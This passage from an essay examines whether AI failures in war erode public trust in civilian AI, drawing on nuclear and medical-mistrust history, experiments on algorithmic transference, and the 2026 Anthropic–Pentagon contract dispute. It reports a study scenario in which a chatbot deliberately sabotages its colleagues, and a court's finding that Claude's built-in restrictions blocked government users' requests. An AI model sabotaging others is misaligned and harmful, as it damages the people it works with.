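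### Nuclear power in the country of Hiroshima

Japan began its civilian nuclear programme in the same years. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced "Atoms for Peace", a proposal to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Japanese politicians proposed their country's first nuclear research budget in early March 1954, days before the news about the *Lucky Dragon 5* broke, and they went ahead despite the protests that followed. A 1955 law restricted nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. In 1956 the Peace Memorial Museum in Hiroshima hosted an exhibition promoting those purposes. By early 2011 Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied nearly 30% of its electricity.

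Japan could build nuclear power stations despite the memory of Hiroshima because most Japanese took the bombing as a lesson about war and weapons. The politicians Saito quotes wanted Japan to lead the world against nuclear weapons, which was compatible with building power stations. Supporters of nuclear energy could even present it as a way of putting a destructive force to good use. Like the Europeans who judged civilian drones by their purpose, many Japanese seem to have distinguished between military and civilian uses of the same science. Japan also had almost no oil of its own. Without the memory of the bombings, it might have built even more reactors, but it still built one of the world's largest nuclear programmes.

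On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Three reactors melted down and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Support for nuclear energy fell sharply, and no Japanese reactor ran from September 2013 to August 2015. For about a decade, polls generally found that more people opposed restarting the reactors than supported it. In February 2023 a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found a majority in favour of restarting them for the first time since the accident.

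Some Japanese now applied the memory of Hiroshima to nuclear energy as well. The novelist Kenzaburō Ōe called the building of reactors a betrayal of the bomb's victims, and the mayor of Nagasaki urged a move away from nuclear power in the city's peace declaration. As in 1954, a frightening event at home had led people to use an old memory in a new way. But three meltdowns were reason enough to oppose nuclear power, so the memory of the bombings may have added little to the opposition.

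### The last people who remember

At the end of March 2026, 91,105 survivors of the atomic bombings were still alive, with an average age of almost 87, according to Jiji Press' *Fading Family A-Bomb Memories Spur 2nd Generation in Hiroshima*. Hiroshima's education board surveyed 3,630 pupils and found that fewer than one in five had heard about the bombing from their grandparents. Over ten years, the share who had heard about the bombing or the war from their grandparents fell from 38.9% to 19.8% among elementary school pupils and from 30.8% to 13.8% among high school pupils.

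Much of this decline was inevitable, because a ten-year-old's grandparents are likely to be in their sixties or seventies, too young to remember 1945. The pupils may have learned about the bombing from teachers, museums or television instead, so the survey shows only that one way of passing on the memory is disappearing.

In a 2025 newspaper survey of 3,564 atomic bomb survivors, 53% had shared their story with their children, but 28.3% had never told anyone. *Intergenerational Transmission under Extreme Violence*, a preliminary draft by Son that cites this survey, examines whether survivors' children inherited their parents' political views. It compares them with descendants of people from Kokura, which escaped an atomic bomb because of the weather. The survivors' children were more opposed to militarism. Conversations about peace and nuclear weapons seemed to influence them more than descriptions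 of the bombing did, and families who took part in commemorations talked about the bombing more often.

The comparison with Kokura is useful because clouds, not politics, determined which city the bomb hit. The evidence from family conversations is weaker, since parents with strong views may both talk more and take their children to more ceremonies. Another researcher found no transmission within families, which Son attributes to a less suitable sample and method. If the draft's result is right, people can hold a political lesson even when they no longer know the details of the event behind it.

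### The CIA's vaccination campaign

Japan used nuclear power while its memory of the atomic bombings remained strong. In Pakistan, however, a secret CIA operation disguised as a vaccination campaign reduced people's use of vaccines, and the evidence for cause and effect is much stronger than in the Japanese case.

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know the campaign's real purpose. The vaccines were apparently genuine, and it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July.

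The Pakistani Taliban had long opposed vaccination. One of their leaders had claimed on his illegal radio programme that the polio campaign was a Jewish and Christian conspiracy to make Muslims impotent. The ruse proved that a vaccination campaign could be a front for spies, though it did not support the leader's claim. The Taliban used that proof, and a religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi's case as evidence that polio workers could be spies.

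Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured the damage with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much an outcome changed in two groups, one of which had more exposure to an event than the other. Suppose that the share of babies with a polio vaccination falls from 50% to 40% in a district with many supporters of Islamist parties, and from 50% to 48% in a district with few. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

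effect = (40 − 50) − (48 − 50) = −8 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison in the high-support district would show a ten-point fall in the vaccination rate. The method subtracts two of those points, which may have come from something that affected the whole country, such as a vaccine shortage. It assumes that vaccination rates in the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

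In their working paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) applied this to Pakistan. Most children who receive a polio vaccine there have their first dose by three months. Parents of children born after the disclosure therefore decided knowing about the ruse, while parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided already. The main analysis left out children born in between. To estimate how receptive each district was to the Taliban's message, the researchers used the district's vote share for a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election. The coalition won only 3% nationally but more than 20% in some districts.

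They used a household survey of children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer could see it on the child's vaccination card. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in a district's Islamist vote. (A standard deviation measures how widely the districts' votes were spread.)

| First dose of vaccine against | Average share vaccinated | Effect in percentage points | Effect as a share of the average |
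|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | −5.8 | −14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | −5.4 | −12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | −5.4 | −19% |

The working paper's abstract gives these results as declines of 12% to 20% per standard deviation of Islamist support. The published article gives declines of 23% to 39%. These figures are larger because they describe the decline in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th, a gap of about two standard deviations, not because the effect itself is larger. Neither range estimates how much vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole. In the districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates hardly changed.

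Vaccination rates among children too old to be affected by the disclosure had followed similar trends in districts with more and less Islamist support, which makes the method's main assumption plausible. The fall was probably not due to a lack of vaccines or vaccinators, because the number of vaccination drives changed similarly across districts. Taliban attacks on health workers began only in July 2012, when the last children in the main sample were being born. Parents in districts with more Islamist support also became more cautious about other kinds of medicine, becoming less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to have a traditional attendant at a birth.

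Disease also appears to have increased. A one-standard-deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district each year, nearly double the average. This estimate is less reliable than the one for vaccination because it uses only four years of data and treats all of 2011 as after the disclosure.

### Was it the ruse or the propaganda?

The research design cannot fully separate the effect of Taliban propaganda from that of the ruse itself, because the districts most receptive to the propaganda were also the ones where people may have been angriest at the CIA. But several results suggest that the propaganda was important. Using the 2013 survey in which Fair and colleagues had asked Pakistanis about drones, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination fell more where people relied on informal sources of news, and where more people both supported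 the Taliban and got their news mainly from religious leaders. If news of the ruse had been enough by itself, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed Pakistan's mainstream media, which covered the ruse widely and generally supported vaccination. The survey took place after the ruse was disclosed, however, so the ruse may have changed some of the answers.

Polio vaccination rates also fell by about three percentage points more for girls than for boys. This fits the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise Muslims, especially girls. Anger about espionage would not explain the difference.

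The effect seems to have weakened quite soon. Children born around the time of the disclosure continued to have lower vaccination rates, but the gap was smaller for those born after mid-2012. By then vaccinators had started to carry religious books and videos that declared vaccines safe and permissible under Islam, and to ask local religious leaders for support. The researchers suggest this may have helped restore trust, but they did not test it. Religious endorsements would plausibly work if religious propaganda had caused much of the damage.

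### Forced injections in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments sent medical teams through Cameroon and what are now Chad, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. The teams examined millions of people by force and injected them with drugs of doubtful value that could cause blindness, gangrene or death. For many villagers, this was their first experience of modern medicine.

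*The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) compares French military records of how often colonial medical teams visited each area with modern health surveys. Young children had received about half of nine recommended vaccinations on average, but this share was 5.8 percentage points lower in areas with 15 years of visits, the average number, than in areas with none. People in the visited areas were also 5.4 percentage points more likely to refuse a free blood test for anaemia or HIV.

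The size of the effect on refusals is uncertain. Only 4.8% of respondents refused the test, so subtracting 5.4 points would give a negative refusal rate in areas the teams never visited. The true relationship therefore can't be linear all the way down to zero visits. The more important question is whether the visits caused the mistrust, since the teams might have gone to places that were already different.

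To address this, Lowes and Montero used how well the soil suited cassava relative to millet. People soak cassava in water to remove its cyanide, which exposes them to tsetse flies, so cassava areas appeared to need medical teams more. Using only the differences in visits that soil conditions predicted, they estimated larger effects of 12.5 points on vaccination and 8.2 points on refusals. Cassava might affect vaccination in some other way, so they repeated the test on both sides of the old border between French and British Cameroon. Soil conditions predicted mistrust on the French side but not on the British side, which had no such campaigns.

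The mistrust seems to be specific to medicine. In Cameroon and Gabon, people from heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, police and local government about as much as other people did. The World Bank's health projects did worse in these areas, but its other projects did not. Within Cameroon, the history of a person's own ethnic group strongly predicted refusals, even after researchers accounted for the groups living nearby. This suggests that parents passed their mistrust on to their children, although neighbouring groups' experience also seemed to matter.

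### The Tuskegee study

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of poor black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. Its doctors told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood" but withheld effective drugs, including penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. By the time a journalist exposed the study in 1972, most of the victims had died, many from causes related to syphilis.

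Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, examined how the 1972 disclosure affected older black men elsewhere. They expected a stronger reaction from men who lived closer to Tuskegee and had more in common with the victims. They tested whether the gap between black men and other people changed after the disclosure, and whether it changed more near Tuskegee than far away, which adds a third comparison to the standard difference-in-differences method.

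For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee that black men lived, their visits to doctors fell by 1.29 a year relative to white men and by 0.97 relative to black women. Their mortality was also higher. The disclosure shortened the remaining life expectancy of 45-year-old black men by up to an estimated 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between black and white men in 1980. In a 1998 survey, black men who lived nearer Tuskegee were also more distrustful of doctors.

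These effects are very large for a news story, and the mortality estimate is disputed. The economist Robert Kaestner re-examined the data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024). He accepts that the syphilis study could plausibly have created mistrust, but he finds no credible evidence that it raised black men's mortality and calls the original methods faulty. The original analysis relies on distance from Tuskegee, which is a weakness because places near Tuskegee differ from the rest of the country in many ways. Alsan and Wanamaker had tried to rule this out by repeating their analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee. Tuskegee produced a larger effect than 92% to 98% of them, so coincidence is unlikely but possible.

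The same problem affects research on whether the memory lasted until the COVID-19 pandemic. *The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Hou, Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap in vaccination between black and white Americans closed more slowly in counties nearer Tuskegee. But vaccination rates were lower near Tuskegee whatever a county's racial make-up, so other features of the region could have played a part. It found no similar pattern around Tulsa, Oklahoma, where a white mob attacked a black neighbourhood in 1921. In the University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, Hou attributes the difference to the fact that federal health agencies were involved in Tuskegee and also promoted the vaccine, whereas the government had not been involved in the Tulsa massacre.

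Keeping the memory of a harm alive does not always prolong mistrust. Descendants of the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study run a foundation that commemorates them and campaigns for ethical health care. O'Reilly's *Families of men in notorious syphilis study speak up for vaccination* describes a short documentary in which descendants supported vaccination during the pandemic. They had a stronger claim to trust on this subject than any government agency.

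### Which conditions does battlefield AI meet?

Deception was central in Pakistan and at Tuskegee. People who learn that a doctor lied about the purpose of a treatment have reason to doubt the next doctor too, because they can't easily check what they are told. The colonial teams in Africa relied more on force, so distrust doesn't require deception. In all three medical cases, people later avoided the kind of service that had harmed or deceived them. Fukushima gave people a comparable reason to avoid nuclear power stations, which Hiroshima had not done.

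Most known uses of AI in war don't meet this condition. American officials have openly said that AI helped to choose targets in Iran, and the children at Minab were not harmed through an AI product they had trusted. A closer parallel to the vaccination ruse would be an intelligence agency secretly using a popular chatbot or health app to locate people for strikes. If that became public, users would have reason to suspect the product itself, and they could not easily check a company's assurance that the practice had stopped.

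People who identify with the victims are easier to find, but mainly close to the wars. Many Iranians can see their own children in those who died at Minab, as Palestinians can see their own families in the victims in Gaza. Most people in America or Europe are more like the Japanese who bought *Asahi Graph* in 1952. They may pity the victims without feeling that the same could happen to them.

Iran's government has a strong motive to keep the memory of Minab alive, and it has the schools, ceremonies and broadcasters to do so. Whether this damages trust in AI depends on what the government blames, and it has more to gain from blaming the United States than from blaming software. The Taliban, by contrast, already wanted parents to refuse vaccines and used the ruse as proof. A comparable campaign against AI would need a group that already wanted people to stop using AI, for example because of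 lost jobs, and that presented Minab as evidence.

Such a group would not need to establish exactly what the software did. When a crew member of the *Lucky Dragon 5* died in September 1954, Japanese newspapers and politicians treated him as a victim of radiation. Saito notes that complications of his treatment may have killed him instead, but his death still became a national symbol. Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike is also unresolved, and the answer may matter less for how people remember the strike than for the investigation.

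It is also too early to tell from public reaction in 2026 how people will remember these wars. Hiroshima became a national memory only after radioactive fish reached Japanese markets. People who paid little attention to Minab might see it differently if similar software sent armed police to the wrong house in their town.

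## Do people judge all AI by the actions of one system?

Few people will ever deal with targeting software, so a strike like the one on Minab will change how they treat AI at home only if they take one system's failure as a sign of how other systems will behave. People often do this in experiments, and in most of those experiments they generalise more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. But none of the failures in these experiments happened in a war, and the researchers measured opinions straight after participants had read about the failures.

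### Mistakes in government offices

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) introduced the term "algorithmic transference" in *Algorithmic Transference*. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first study, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost 24 hours of home care a week when the state recalculated her needs. Half read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The second group rated a person doing the same job in Kentucky.

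Ratings averaged 5.32 among participants who read about the algorithm and 4.84 among those who read about the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. If you picked one participant from each group at random, the one who read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The table shows this result with four others.

| What went wrong in the story | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Difference in standard deviations |
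|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security (nationally representative sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks (technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Police monitoring of child abuse | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Technology workers generalised about as much as other people, and scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference. But only people who scored above about 3.2 on a 1-to-5 scale of discomfort with new technology, where the average was 3.4, clearly expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person.

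Every participant who rated an algorithm had first read about a failure, so some of the difference in ratings may come from an existing belief that algorithms are worse than officials at this work. In the unemployment study, the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong, but participants could still assume that algorithms made more than their share of the errors. The ratings show that people expect more mistakes from the second algorithm than from the second person, but they don't show how much the first failure raised that expectation.

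### Do all algorithms seem alike?

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as a group they don't belong to. People tend to think members of other groups are more alike than members of their own. Participants in the unemployment study also rated how similar to one another either the algorithms or the people doing this work were likely to be. Algorithms averaged 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected failure. However, participants rated similarity after predicting failure, so some may have called the algorithms alike to justify their prediction.

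A further experiment with 403 people is more convincing because it varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants also read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had very little in common. This lowered the second algorithm's rating from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The result partly answers the objection about existing beliefs, since people who thought algorithms were bad at calculating benefits would have little reason to change their minds on learning that the algorithms differed. But news reports about a strike seldom explain how targeting software differs from the software in a hospital.

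Another experiment, with 304 people, tested the effect of human oversight. When the second algorithm made the final decision, its rating was 5.39. When it only assisted a person who decided, the rating was 4.30, about the same as for a person working without an algorithm (4.60). This suggests that a failure in war might reduce acceptance of medical AI less when a doctor supervises it than when it decides by itself. But the algorithm that failed in the story had no human supervisor, whereas people approved the targets in Iran. Someone who hears about Minab could conclude that human oversight does not prevent terrible mistakes, and so find it less reassuring in a hospital too.

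In all these studies, the second algorithm did much the same job as the first. People have more reason to generalise from one state's benefits software to another's than from a targeting system to a medical scanner, so the results probably overestimate how much a military failure would affect people's views of other kinds of AI.

### Would people still use the service?

Three of the studies asked people how likely they would be to apply for a public service if they needed it, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). After reading about a failure, people were less willing to apply when an algorithm would handle their case than when a person would.

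| Service | Reluctance if an algorithm handles the case | Reluctance if a person handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Welfare payments for families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 |

Consumer protection was the only area where people, on average, leaned against using the algorithm's service. Someone who can't work may apply for disability benefits whatever they think of the software. This fits the idea that people can still accept AI after losing trust in it.

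Expected errors accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the extra reluctance. Much of the rest could be a dislike of having an algorithm judge one's case, which people may have felt even without reading about a failure. In the police study, participants also rated their trust in a second police department, averaging 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person, the largest effect in the series. Police work is the closest of these services to military force, but one study is not enough to show that this explains the size of the effect.

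### A chatbot that sabotages its colleagues

People may see a strike on a school as a technical error or as a moral wrong. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied how people generalise from moral wrongs. In its first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, on the day of an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to create an excuse for falling behind, and the damage disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its whole group were to behave immorally.

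The second study, with 684 participants, used the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal. Participants rated AIs in general and humans in general instead of assistants.

| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
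| Humans in general (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 (could be chance) |

Some participants read a story in which nothing went wrong, so these figures show how much the misconduct itself changed opinion. In Study 1, it damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant, and the difference between 1.19 and 0.82 could be due to chance. This is in tension with the research on government services, where people generalised more from algorithms. In Study 2, the sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

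The researchers call this a double standard and suggest that AIs seem more alike than humans do. The averages allow another explanation. Even after the sabotage, people expected less immoral behaviour from AIs than from humans. They already knew a lot about human wrongdoing, so one dishonest human assistant may have told them little new, while their higher opinion of AI had further to fall. If so, AI's reputation should become harder to change as people gain experience with it. Only about a fifth of the participants in Study 2 used AI or robotic devices at work.

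Manoli and colleagues did not test either explanation. They also simultaneously changed the assistant's name, the group and the number of groups people rated, so it is unclear which change stopped people from generalising about humans. They excluded about a fifth of the people recruited for Study 2 for leaving answers incomplete or failing checks of their attention and understanding of the story. Newspaper readers can be just as inattentive, which would weaken the effect outside the laboratory.

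### Later experiments and contrary results

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison between AI and human errors in four new experiments. People again generalised more from AI errors, which makes it less likely that the original finding was a fluke or applied only to benefits offices. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. That would explain why people expect the same system to fail again, but to expect a different system to fail, they must also think the two have something in common. Both explanations could therefore be partly right.

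Spillover can also reach systems that do different work. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), participants used several algorithms for different tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which reviews this research, reports that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

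In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 participants used the same simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed for each task. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, so they carried over part of their opinion even though the tasks had little in common. Claude, which has both military and civilian users, is the closest real case. If opinions of it carried over at the same rate, a 10-point loss of confidence in its military work would reduce confidence in its ability to write an email by 3 or 4 points. However, participants in the experiment used the AI themselves, and opinions formed from news of a war may carry over less.

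Other research suggests that people are more forgiving of algorithms than of humans. Longoni and colleagues describe earlier studies in which a company's brand suffered less when harm was caused by an algorithm than by a person, and in which discrimination by algorithms caused less outrage than discrimination by humans. These results are compatible with Longoni and colleagues' own, because the earlier studies concern the company or system at fault rather than others like it. A person could blame an army less for a strike because software had proposed the target, and still expect other software to fail.

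The effect of a failure may also depend on what people think failed. In another of their studies, participants read that an algorithm, a person or a company had miscalculated benefits, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. They gave the second algorithm 5.14, the second person 4.46 and the second company 4.21. A report that blames "AI" for a strike may therefore damage confidence in other AI more than one that blames the Pentagon or a contractor.

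Companies can still suffer from one another's scandals. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that this happens when people place the companies in the same category and see the failure as typical of it. They add that people make this connection more easily when a company advertises itself as "AI-driven". Their evidence consists of news stories, and one example is doubtful. They write that the share prices of Waymo and Zoox fell after an accident involving Cruise, but neither company had publicly traded shares of its own at the time.

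### How long did car crashes affect opinion?

Driverless cars offer better evidence of what happens outside the laboratory. In May 2016 a driver died while using a Tesla's driver-assistance system. After the news broke at the end of June, the consultancy AlixPartners found that interest in self-driving had fallen by about three percentage points, according to Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016). The survey covered just over 1,500 people, so a change that small could be due to chance.

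The reaction was stronger in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The previous December, the American motoring organisation AAA had found that 63% of drivers would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) reports that the figure was 73% after the crash. But it had been 78% in early 2017, so opinion had already shifted by more than ten points within a year without a similar crash to explain it.

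Another survey happened to begin about two weeks before the Uber crash and ran until the end of April. *Automated Vehicle Failure* reports that trust, acceptance, general impressions and perceived safety all fell significantly among its 1,409 respondents after the crash. About a month later, trust, acceptance and general impressions had returned to their earlier levels, but perceived safety had not.

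*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* describes a similar pattern over several days. People followed bad advice from an algorithm less than equally bad advice from a human, but the difference was largest at first and then faded. Both studies suggest that reactions measured within minutes overestimate lasting damage. Neither measured whether one system's failure changed how people judged other kinds of AI, and a war may produce new failures before people forget the first.

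### Could an opinion poll detect the effect?

A real but small spillover could easily escape notice. Suppose that half the public hears of a strike that involved AI, and that 40% of those people blame the AI. If their trust in civilian AI falls by 0.5 on a 7-point scale and nobody else's changes, the average falls by:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 points

The 40% is a guess, and the half-point fall is an assumption, though the fall is about as large as the differences in the first three studies of government services.

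A researcher would compare a survey before the strike with another one after it. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is typical of these experiments, each survey needs this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 3,500

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a change when there is none. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With the usual 1,000 people per survey, power drops to about 32%, and the pollster would miss the fall about two times out of three. Polls of that size can detect a ten-point jump like AAA's, but finding no significant change after a strike would be poor evidence that opinion had not changed.

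Interviewing the same people twice requires a smaller sample, because each person's answer can be compared with their own earlier one. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 1,060 people would be enough. Even a clear fall would not show that the strike caused it, since people might have read about job losses or a chatbot scandal in the meantime.

### How to test for military-to-civilian spillover

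The nuclear experiments come closest to such a test, but nuclear technology's military and civilian uses share the hazard of radiation. For AI, researchers could add a civilian failure and a military success to the basic survey experiment, which already includes an AI-assisted strike, a human-planned strike and an unrelated event.

| Story | What comparing it with the first story shows |
|---|---|
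| AI proposes a target, an officer approves it and the strike hits a school | – |
| Human analysts propose the same target, with the same result | The effect of AI's involvement |
| AI wrongly stops payments to families | Whether a military failure does more damage than a civilian one |
| AI helps to intercept missiles aimed at a city | Whether success in war has a different effect from failure |
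| An unrelated event | The combined effect of AI, war and civilian deaths |

All five groups would then answer the same questions about civilian AI. This would avoid the main weakness of the studies of government services, in which one group judged an algorithm and the other a person. The questions should cover systems increasingly unlike the one in the story, such as a chatbot from the same company, software that recognises tumours and software that screens job applicants. If trust fell only in the chatbot, people would be judging a product or its maker rather than AI in general.

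Researchers should also observe what people do, for example by giving participants a paid task and letting them choose between help from an AI and help from a person. At the end, they could ask participants whether they blamed the software, the officer or the government. They could also usefully ask about military AI, because Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see benefits in AI are more favourable to its military use. If the story about family payments reduced support for military AI, that would suggest that civilian uses also affect opinions of military ones.

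Everyone in the experiment hears the news, so under the earlier assumptions the average effect would be 0.20 points rather than 0.10. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 880 people per group, or 4,400 in all. Researchers would need to question the same people again after a month to find out whether the effect lasts. If a quarter of them dropped out, the experiment would have to start with about 5,900 people.

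The follow-up a month later creates an ethical problem if the stories are invented. Researchers normally tell participants the truth at the end of a session, but this could remove the effect they want to measure. Leaving people to believe in an invented massacre for a month would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead use accurate reports of real strikes and vary how much the reports mention AI, though many participants may already know about the strikes. They could also run a survey continuously, so that it is already under way when the next strike happens, as the car survey was before the Uber crash.

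## How did customers, workers and voters react to AI companies' military contracts?

Most participants in the experiments on algorithmic transference only had to say what they thought of another system, but in early 2026 many Americans acted on their objections to a military contract. They deleted ChatGPT after its maker, OpenAI, agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The protesters' favourite alternative was Claude, which the American military was using in its war on Iran at the time. ChatGPT still had more users that summer than before the agreement, and there is little sign that people gave up AI.

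### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

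Anthropic was willing to work for the armed forces, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke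 company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

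The published contract is weaker on weapons than that list suggests. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause adds no requirement beyond those rules. OpenAI relies more on the technical limit of running its models only in the cloud and not on the weapon itself. It also keeps its own safety software and some of its staff involved. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that these limits would hold.

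On 2 March, after several days of criticism, OpenAI added wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. It announced no change to the clause on weapons.

### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do so, and the company could not alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating, and one of its officials wrote "we are very close here" the day after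 Hegseth signed the formal designation.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one under a broader 2018 law. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

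The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling remains in force, but the appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expected the court to agree because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

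### How many people deleted ChatGPT?

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February. This is the most widely quoted figure. The table shows daily changes in several of Sensor Tower's US estimates, as reported by Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. A dash means that Lee gives no figure.

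| US estimate | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

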